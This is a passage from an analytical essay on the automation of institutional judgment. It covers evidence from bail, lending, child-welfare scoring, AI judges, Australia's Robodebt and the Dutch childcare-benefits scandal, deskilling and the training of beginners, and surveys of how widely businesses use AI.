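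Random assignment removes much of the selective labels problem here. The lender still did not know what refused applicants would have done, but both groups started with the same mix of applicants, so it could compare the results of the two processes. (A process that refused more people might report fewer defaults for that reason alone, so the number of loans matters as well as their quality.)

The experiment also suggests that underwriters had motives besides lending well. The gap was wider around the cut-offs in the lending rules where an underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the company's. Indarte (2021), in slides about the study that are also titled *Rise of the Machines*, summarised this as people doing worse when there was more to gain from manipulation. An underwriter with discretion can use what she knows about a borrower or bend a rule for her own benefit, and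 head office may not be able to tell which she has done.

None of this refutes Stein's account of small-business lending, because his loan officer had years to form an opinion of a company's president, while a car-loan underwriter is unlikely to have known the borrower at all. Profit is also the lender's measure of success, and borrowers who paid the algorithm's higher interest rates might not agree that it did a better job.

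Many lenders have nevertheless kept their underwriters. In a paper on automated lending, Khoei calls it a puzzle that some lenders automate a large share of their decisions while others still rely mainly on people. One possible explanation is that algorithms trained on defaults from ordinary years could be a poor guide in a sudden recession. A lender might then want an underwriter who could ask a borrower whether his employer was about to close.

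### When the score itself is wrong

The most encouraging evidence for human judgment comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children in each case, calculated from public records. It later discovered that a software fault had fed some wrong inputs into the calculation, often zeros in place of real figures, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made.

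Staff did not follow the scores blindly, and they tended to pick out cases that their colleagues also judged to be serious. When the score on the screen was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families found that more than half of the cases scored too low needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

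Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake because of the fault. The lower rate shows some correction, but staff still investigated most of the wrongly marked families. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study from Maryland in which human error had altered the sentences recommended to judges. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

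The Allegheny study does not show that staff knew more than a working model would have. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the staff's decisions mainly with the score that the model should have given. Much of what the staff used was probably in the county's records, which they could still read. They had also listened to the call and had learned the job before the score was introduced. The check against social workers' findings is useful, but those findings exist only for cases that staff chose to investigate, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

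These results are consistent with those from the bail court, because an official can be less accurate than a working model and still be a useful check on a broken one. Suppose that overrides lead to 2 fewer correct decisions in every 100 on an ordinary day, but 40 more in every 100 on a day when the data are faulty. Allowing them is worthwhile if the data are faulty on more than about one day in 21. The office could also do better on both kinds of day by letting staff override only when they can point to a specific mistake in the data, or by using software to flag suspicious zeros.

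### Sympathy and the law

In the bail court, the law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was fairly clear what counted as a mistake. This is less clear in most of a judge's work. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

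The judges responded to the sympathetic portrayal and not to the precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, as had law students in the same experiment as the judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked. They describe it as a "formalist" judge, one who applies the law as written whatever the circumstances.

On one reading, the judges were biased. How sympathetic a defendant seems can depend on his lawyer's skill, or on whether he reminds the judge of someone she knows. If judges let sympathy outweigh precedent, two people who did the same thing will get different results, and nobody can predict what a court will do. In a noise audit, this variation would count against the judges.

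On the other reading, the judges knew something that the students and the model had yet to learn. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and an experienced judge may notice when a rule is about to produce a result the legislators would not have wanted. She may be right that a defendant deserves leniency even if she cannot say why. Judges have decades of practice that students lack, and it is at least possible that this practice teaches them when to depart from the rules. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* includes a comment from the *Washington Post* that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing.

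The experiment cannot show which reading is right, because it has no independent measure of a good decision. It is also small, with 31 judges split across four versions of the case, or about eight per version. A better design would vary the reason for sympathy. For example, the defendant might have risked his life to protect prisoners in one version and simply have a charming family in another. The wisdom reading would look much stronger if judges were lenient only in the first version, and would be hard to defend if they were equally lenient in both.

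Newer models may also behave differently. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, run six experiments on the same tension between rules and circumstances, with about 50,000 decisions by models, laypeople and legal professionals. Even their models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are no longer current. A developer could presumably train a model to give more weight to sympathy, so formalism may be specific to these systems. Someone would then have to decide how much weight is right, a question judges have so far settled case by case. Posner does not take his results as a reason to replace judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which he argued that language models are unlikely to replace them soon.

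### One score for several purposes

Researchers tend to study decisions with measurable outcomes. The bail study measures misconduct, the hiring studies mainly measure how long people stay, and the lending study measures profit and default. Angelova and colleagues had good legal grounds for using a single measure, and their results held when they looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime. They point out that the same method would be much harder to use for sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims.

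A benefits office also has more than one aim. Suppose a caseworker's interviews lead her to override two correct recommendations in every hundred claims, but also to notice five people who qualify for help they had not asked for. Researchers who scored only the original decisions would recommend removing her, but if they followed all hundred people for a year, they might recommend keeping her interviews and ignoring her overrides. A job's hidden functions are most likely to go unmeasured when an office has several aims, because researchers do not measure outcomes they have not thought of.

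An official who scores badly on one measure can always claim to be serving some other purpose. The claim deserves attention when she can name the purpose and someone can check it. Hoffman and colleagues checked such a claim by testing whether managers' hiring exceptions had brought in more productive workers. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists several reasons to let judges override an algorithm, including faulty data, unusual facts and the greater legitimacy that people may see in a human decision. Researchers can test the first two by checking whether overrides are more accurate in such cases. Legitimacy could justify keeping a judge even if her overrides made decisions less accurate.

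### An experiment that could separate knowledge from error

A ministry could test whether its caseworkers' private knowledge is useful by having two caseworkers and two copies of a model judge the same claims separately. One caseworker interviews the claimant and reads the file, while the other reads only the file. One copy of the model receives only the file, while the other also receives a recording of the interview. Auditors who do not know any of the decisions then investigate every claim on which the four disagree, including those that the ministry refused. This avoids selective labels, because a claimant's eligibility does not depend on what the ministry decided.

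If the caseworker who did the interview was right more often than her colleague with the file, she learned something useful from it. If she was right less often, the interview probably misled her, perhaps because she reacted to an accent or a nervous manner. If the interview helped her but the model with the recording did just as well, her knowledge was merely unrecorded, and the ministry could capture it by recording interviews. If she was still more accurate than the model, her advantage might be tacit knowledge, or something in the room that the microphone missed.

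The ministry could add a lottery to learn about consequences as well as eligibility. Whenever a caseworker wanted to override the model, chance would determine whether her decision or the model's took effect, and researchers would later check which claimants had fallen behind on their rent. A court could not easily do the same, since few people would accept jailing a defendant by lottery. Researchers who study bail will probably have to keep using rotas.

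A ministry could use such a lottery to learn within a year whether overrides help in general, and so whether to allow them, but it would need many years of data on each caseworker to find the few whose judgment was better than the model's. Suppose that a caseworker overrides the model 100 times a year, that the lottery puts 50 of those overrides into effect, and that about 30% of claimants get into difficulty either way. The measured difference in that rate between the two groups would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points in each direction. With 200 such caseworkers, the uncertainty for all of them together would fall to about 1.3 points.

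The ministry should also test what happens when the model fails. It could plant false scores in old child abuse reports with known outcomes and ask staff to decide those cases again, since it could not plant them in live reports. Comparing staff who learned the job before the model arrived with staff who have always had it would show whether both groups catch the mistakes.

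## Whether institutions notice lost judgment and can restore it

If a ministry replaces its caseworkers and the change turns out badly, someone has to discover the harm and undo it. In the ten-year example, replacing the office at once was better than running a trial only if both steps took less than about two years. Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands recorded how long the governments took to correct benefit systems that had harmed many thousands of people. Critics of automation often cite both cases, which raises the question of whether lost judgment caused them.

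### Robodebt

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on her earnings each fortnight, but employers could report those earnings to the tax office as a single annual figure. When the fortnightly and annual records disagreed, the Department of Human Services used to treat the mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year it gave compliance officers the roughly 20,000 files that looked worst. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch was still unexplained, asked the employer for more detailed pay records. This description comes from the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

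The system Australians came to call Robodebt cut out most of the officer's work. It asked the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If she did not reply, or confirmed the yearly total without realising what would follow, the system spread her earnings evenly over the period her employer had given, often the full year. It then recalculated her benefits from these averages and demanded that she repay the difference.

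In an invented example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The system averages her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and bills her for A$2,275 that she does not owe.

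The department planned 866,857 of these reviews for the first three financial years. Only about 40% of people made contact in its 2015 pilots, so it had reason to expect that most recipients would have their earnings averaged. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

Officials had identified the problem before the system existed. In November 2014 a policy official in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the rules, wrote that averaging did "not accord with legislation" and could produce the wrong debt. He added that the other department, which had proposed the scheme, already had the power to ask employers for the correct figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes his advice and describes what followed. Two of his colleagues recalled finding the proposal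 laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear, but they did not tell the other department this. The Department of Social Services' lawyers gave similar but more cautious advice in December, and nobody passed it on before Christmas. In March 2015 Cabinet's spending committee approved the scheme based on a document that did not mention averaging.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists many later warnings, which were just as clear. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her superiors that the department was asking staff to ignore evidence that people owed nothing. A year later she wrote to the head of the department. Members of an appeals tribunal also found that averages could not prove a debt, but the department corrected only those cases and went on averaging everyone else's earnings. The tribunal did not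 publish these decisions, so few outsiders knew about them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and accepted the departments' assurances.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and its solicitor-general had advised that averages could not establish a debt. That was five years after the first written warning and almost three years after newspapers widely reported false debts.

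The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. At the *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out the royal commission's estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million to run and wind back, and had saved A$406 million. The government had hoped to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in further compensation. Some recipients will wait until at least mid-2028 for their share, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Two mothers told the royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

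Lost tacit knowledge explains very little of this. Compliance officers knew that people's wages vary, but so did the legislators who based benefits on each fortnight's earnings, and anyone could state the objection in a sentence. The main causes were an unlawful rule and leaders who ignored or concealed warnings about it. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

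Experience did matter when the department dealt with the consequences. The online system worked so badly that the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says these staff lacked the necessary expertise. A department can hire people in a few weeks, but teaching them to work out someone's earnings from five years ago takes longer.

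### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and worked out afterwards what they had been entitled to. From 2013 it used a statistical model to help choose which applications its officials should examine. The model gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The official who received a high-scoring application did not learn why the model had selected it.

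The repayment demands that followed could be ruinous, because a parent who had received €10,000 and paid €100 too little towards her own share of the cost could have to return the full amount. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, although this figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

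Here, too, an insider explained the problem in writing. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. That year the National Ombudsman also criticised how some of the same parents had been treated. The highest administrative court continued to allow full repayment demands until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

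The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concludes in its English summary that ministers and legislators made bad laws, agencies broke the law in applying them, and judges failed to protect people. Budget cuts had reduced the quality of service, and the prospect of recovering money gave agencies a reason to look for fraud where there was none.

This case supports the argument from tacit knowledge slightly more than Robodebt does. An official who could see why the model had selected a family, and could speak to the parents, might have recognised an honest mistake. The inquiry recommends a right to personal contact with the government, which suggests that parents had struggled to reach anyone who could help. But an official who recognised the mistake would still have worked under rules that treated mistakes as fraud.

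Compensating the victims has produced errors in the other direction. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper investigation's finding that the finance ministry had paid €30,000 each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, which comes to €600 million. An office that has lost track of who was honest may need a lot of time and money to find out. The standard payment was meant to spare real victims another long demand for documents, so it may have been worth making even though the ministry knew that some of the money would go to people who were not victims.

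Neither system resembled current AI. Robodebt mostly did simple division, and the Dutch model sorted applications for people to examine. A current language model could detect from a student's payslips that she stopped working in June. But if a department told it to average her income instead, it could also write her a more persuasive letter about a debt she did not owe.

Hartzog and Silbey worry that automation removes the people who might object. Taylor and Palmen were still there and objected, but neither had the authority to stop the system. In Australia, it took lawyers and judges outside the department to do that. A ministry that wants its staff to act as a safeguard therefore has to give someone both the knowledge to see that a system is failing and the power to halt it.

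### Companies that changed their minds

When customers are waiting on the phone, a company can discover much faster that replacing staff was a mistake. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to a workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them.

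That took about a month. The bank could reverse its decision easily because the people who knew the work were still within reach and a queue of callers is hard to overlook. It seems to have misjudged how many calls it would receive rather than overlooked something its staff knew.

The Swedish payments company Klarna mostly succeeded in replacing customer-service agents with AI. In 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. He began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But Klarna kept the assistant, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Judging by these figures, which are the company's own, Klarna seems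 to have been wrong that AI could handle some of the work, perhaps the most difficult part, but right about the rest.

IBM changed course for a different reason. In February 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people expected AI to do. She argued that a company that stops hiring beginners saves money at first but later runs short of experienced managers. IBM also rewrote the jobs so that junior human-resources staff, for example, now step in when a chatbot can't answer an employee's question.

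Such stories don't show how often replacement fails. Companies have good reason not to publicize a gradual decline in their service, and journalists may not be interested in replacements that work well.

### When people stop practising

LaMoreaux worried about people who never learn a job, but those who already know one may also lose skill if a machine does most of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about the people who run industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator then has to deal with an unusual problem, with less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day.

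Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of an automated plant may hide the problem, because they still have the skills they acquired before automation. The people who replace them will not have those skills. Monitoring the system is also hard, because hardly anyone can pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something that almost never goes wrong. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators rarely get to practise.

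In the 2025 paper *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI analysed the camera video and marked possible adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, so the researchers could compare the unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

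The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

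This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill might explain the result. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, also lower than before its introduction. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Or the doctors may have become so much less attentive that AI only partly made up for it. Three months would be a surprisingly short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, though a habit of searching carefully might lapse sooner. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them examine the same recordings unaided.

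### Why employers may train too few beginners

The endoscopists had learned their skill before AI arrived. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens when AI takes over the work that beginners used to learn from. Each person in the model spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. Production requires an expert's tacit knowledge and some routine work, which either novices or machines can do. Novices who do the routine work meet experts and observe how they work. When these novices become experts, their skill equals the best they have seen or the best idea they have had, whichever is greater.

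Employers in this model automate more junior work than is good for society. Ide assumes that novices have no savings and that experts do not care about later generations. Suppose a machine costs £20,000 a year and a novice needs £24,000 to live on. A year's work would teach her skills worth £10,000 to her later and £5,000 to people she will one day teach. Employing her costs £4,000 more than the machine but creates £15,000 of value. She would work for £18,000 in return for the training if she could live on it, but she can't, and her future pupils can't contribute, so the employer buys the machine.

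Machines therefore make current experts more productive but leave future experts with less knowledge. If machines are expensive, novices and experts meet often and knowledge keeps growing. At a moderate cost, growth slows but continues. If machines are cheap and there is little tacit knowledge to begin with, so few novices learn from experts that the knowledge gradually declines and growth stops.

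Ide derives a formula for how many percentage points of annual growth an economy loses permanently:

100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)]

Here *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over. Ide sets the growth rate before automation (*g*) at 2%, the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (*x*) at 65%, the measure of how widely experts differ in their knowledge (θ) at 0.5, and the number of years people spend at each career stage (*T*) at 20.

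Ide estimates that if machines take over 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. Another economist cautiously estimates that AI will bring a one-time 0.71% increase in output. Combining the two, Ide finds that the gain disappears within 15 years and that by 2100 output is 2.72% lower than it would have been without AI. If machines take over 30% of the tasks and the one-time gain is 7%, annual growth falls by 0.35 percentage points. The gain then disappears in less than 20 years, and output in 2100 is about 14% lower than without AI.

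Ide says this calculation is not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on *x*, the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. If *x* is 30% instead of 65%, automating 30% of entry-level tasks reduces growth by only 0.07 points. The calculation also leaves out any new ideas that AI might produce, which could easily outweigh a loss of this size. It also assumes that all entry-level tasks teach something. A junior caseworker probably learns a lot from phoning claimants and very little from renaming scanned documents, so the ministry could automate the renaming without harming her education.

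The model is more useful for explaining who bears the loss. A manager who automates junior work saves money this year, but the resulting shortage of experts may fall on another employer fifteen years later. Even an employer that understands this may prefer to hire people whom others have trained. A ministry has a stronger reason to train its own benefits caseworkers, because hardly anyone else employs them.

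### Whether entry-level jobs are disappearing

The best-known evidence on junior jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Both figures are relative gaps, so neither is the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

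Another 2025 study, by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, found that American firms that adopted generative AI came to employ fewer juniors than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer. An employer can reduce its junior staff this way without dismissing anyone, so no one complains of losing a job. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had hardly changed earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied.

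Remote work is a rival explanation for the American figures. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, and these jobs also moved out of the office during the pandemic. A manager may hesitate to hire a beginner who won't have colleagues nearby. There is good evidence that distance makes training harder. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company whose campus had two main buildings. Engineers in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more comments on their work than those with a teammate in the other building. This advantage largely disappeared when the pandemic closed the offices.

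Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested this explanation in their original paper by leaving out jobs that people can do from home, and the pattern remained. That counts against remote work as the whole explanation, but remote work could still account for part of the gap. Interest rates also rose sharply in the year ChatGPT appeared, and employers who expect hard times often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

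Under either explanation, a beginner who was never hired doesn't learn tacit knowledge from the office's experts. But the remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, employers could bring novices and experts back into the same room, and a tax on automating entry-level work, one of the policies Ide suggests, would do little good.

### What output measures miss

An essay in Social Europe argues that a ministry's own statistics won't reveal a loss of judgment, because almost everything an institution measures about itself is output, and AI keeps output up. The essay cites a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants saved around 26 minutes a day with an AI assistant. At that rate, 17 people working seven-and-a-half-hour days would together save roughly one full-time worker's hours. If the ministry then leaves a junior post empty, it will process as many claims as before, but nobody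 will be learning in that post.

Suppose that an AI system gets 95 of every 100 claims right, and that experienced caseworkers catch three of the five errors without overturning any correct decisions, so the office gets 98 right. Ten years later, their successors catch only one error in ten, and the office gets 95.5 right. An auditor who checks a few dozen files a month could easily overlook that drop of 2.5 claims per 100. Then a software fault leaves the system right only 60 times in 100. The old staff would have raised that to 84, but the new staff raise it only to 64, a difference of 20.

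An output measure can also count harm as success. Early papers for Robodebt recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%, and the department expected the savings to come from debts. Every false debt that someone paid therefore made the scheme look more successful, until the government had to repay the money.

Social Europe proposes that institutions periodically test what their staff can do without AI, and track the gap between assisted and unassisted performance as a "dependency index". Testing is a good idea, but the gap is a poor measure of lost judgment because it also grows when the AI improves.

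| | Right with AI | Right without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Later, with better AI and equally skilled staff | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Later, with the same AI and less skilled staff | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

A ministry that looked only at the last column would react the same way to an improvement and a loss. It would do better to compare its staff's unassisted score with scores from earlier years on claims of similar difficulty.

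A test also needs to cover the skills most at risk. Social Europe cites aviation, where pilots fly by hand to stay in practice. But in a 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with various levels of automation switched off. They still handled the controls mostly well, but had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a benefits office that tested only whether caseworkers can still calculate a payment could miss a decline in the skill more at risk, which is noticing that a whole batch of payments looks wrong. Planting false scores in a batch of old claims, as in the test for the child-welfare hotline, would come closer to testing that skill.

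Some skills are not worth keeping. A bank does not need clerks who can add up a ledger by hand, because calculators almost never fail and are cheap to replace. Testing is worth the staff time for skills the office would need if the system failed, or uses to check the system's work. The results also have to reach someone who can act on them, or a falling score will have as little effect as Colleen Taylor's emails did.

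Managers could also try to estimate the loss before they automate a job. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, proposes a protocol for this. The protocol scores each job from 0 to 1 on the tacit knowledge that automation would put at risk. How hard the knowledge is to write down makes up 40% of the score, how hard the loss would be to reverse 30%, and how much damage errors would do 30%. A job that scores 0.70 or more stays with a person.

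The protocol requires managers to state their assumptions, but its numbers come from agreement among the laboratory's own experts, who applied them to invented job profiles. Its example of a senior role that demands a lot of expert judgment scores only about 0.56, too low to keep the role human on grounds of tacit knowledge. The protocol also assumes that the score rises by 0.03 a year as AI handles the routine cases and people's knowledge fades, which would bring the same role to 0.71 in five years. A bank that looked only at today's score could automate a job it would have wanted to protect by 2031. Rodríguez Arias and his co-authors therefore project scores up to five years ahead and require a new review when a projection crosses the threshold.

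### Knowledge that would have been lost anyway

Institutions were losing know-how long before AI. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a classified material, to refurbish nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that nearly all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the results were poor. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity in one of its ingredients, which a modern cleaning step was removing. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered. Recovering the knowledge delayed the programme by about a year, but its engineers now understand the process better than the original workers did.

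So the right comparison for a benefits office with AI is an office whose staff age and leave. If a tenth of its caseworkers leave each year, about a third of today's staff will still be there in ten years. What the others knew will survive only if they taught it to someone or left a record. AI can greatly reduce the work of recording it. A system could listen to a caseworker's interviews for her last two years, ask her about the decisions it failed to predict, and store her answers with the cases. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues include "gradual knowledge capture" in their recommendations for jobs in which AI assists and a person decides.

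AI could also train new staff. A new caseworker might wait years to meet a claimant who is hiding a violent partner, or one whose employer has falsified her payslips. With a good set of old cases, an AI tutor could give her fifty such interviews in a month and tell her after each one what experienced staff had noticed. The call-centre agents kept some of their improvement when their assistant failed, which suggests that people can learn from such a system, although the agents' problems were simpler and they quickly found out whether a solution had worked.

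Ide's model also allows for this. He finds that AI co-pilots, systems that experts can consult, partly make up for the automation of junior work by helping people who learned too little early in their careers. But they also give novices less incentive to learn, since novices can expect to consult the co-pilot later. A tutor that made novices commit to their own decision before showing them the expert's would probably weaken that incentive less than an assistant that always answered first.

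Even a good archive goes out of date. A ministry that stopped hiring juniors because it had one would save their wages, but it would need another way to learn what had changed since its experienced caseworkers left.

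## How quickly AI is entering institutions and what it decides there

Few organisations have gone as far as that ministry, but it is hard to tell how far the others have gone because "AI adoption" can mean at least five things. It can mean that staff have *access* to a system, that they *use* it, that the system *completes whole tasks* (such as checking every document in a claim), that it *decides without a person* (which is substitution), or that the organisation *removes posts*.

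In a hypothetical benefits office, all 100 caseworkers have a licence for an AI assistant, and 60 used it last week. The assistant checks the documents on its own for three claims in ten, but it has never stopped anyone's payments. The ministry has also cut ten posts to meet a savings target it set before it bought the assistant. The supplier could truthfully report 100% adoption, a researcher 60%, and a union ten lost jobs. A claimant who asked how often a machine decides cases like hers would be told "never". The five measures also need not rise in order, since a ministry can remove posts before AI has taken over any of their work.

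### Three versions of one question

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks, but it has changed the question twice, which makes its figures easy to misread. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives the wordings. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", so a factory that used AI only to write advertisements could answer yes. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. Much of that increase probably came from the new wording. By October 2026, with the wording unchanged, the figure for these firms had risen to about 41%.

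Across firms of all sizes, the share reporting AI use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to bureau data reproduced in the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Then President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the bureau changed its question to match. The share answering yes hardly changed in the next two surveys, at 24.2% and 25.0%. In the first of these, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and "no" answers fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The new name may have confused some firms.

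These percentages count a bakery with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a longer version of the survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. The 32% is not the share of workers who use AI, because a bank counts as a user even if only its marketing department has tried it. Only about 10% of the businesses that received the longer survey answered it, so the results could be wrong if firms that use AI were more or less willing to reply than other firms.

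### From use to lost jobs

Other surveys give very different figures, mainly because they ask different people. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people, many of them executives at large companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc, but full integration* (2026) describes a survey of small-business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme and are probably more ambitious than most. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals, some of whom may use AI at work without telling their employer. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between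 businesses and generations* (2026) gives estimates for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Measure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 25% of US firms, late October 2026 | Kent Applied, from Census data |
| Use | 20% of OECD firms with 10 or more staff, and 52% of those with 250 or more, 2025 | IT-Online |
| Use | 41% of individuals in a US survey (generative AI for work), November 2025 | Allen |
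| Use | 69% of firms in four countries | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Use | 86% of small businesses from one training programme | The Tribune |
| Use | 89% of organisations in McKinsey's survey | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Whole tasks | At most 34% of US firms that use AI have it replace any task | Bonney and colleagues |
| Whole tasks | 40% of large organisations have moved AI agents beyond pilots | Tinkoff and colleagues |
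| Posts removed | 2% of US firms | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Posts removed | 14% of organisations that use AI | Tinkoff and colleagues |

None of these figures measures how often AI decides without a person. The 40% for agents, up from 27% a year earlier, may come closest. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Organisations most often use agents in IT, software engineering and internal document management. But an agent can complete a whole task, such as writing a program for an engineer to approve, without deciding anything about a borrower or a claimant.

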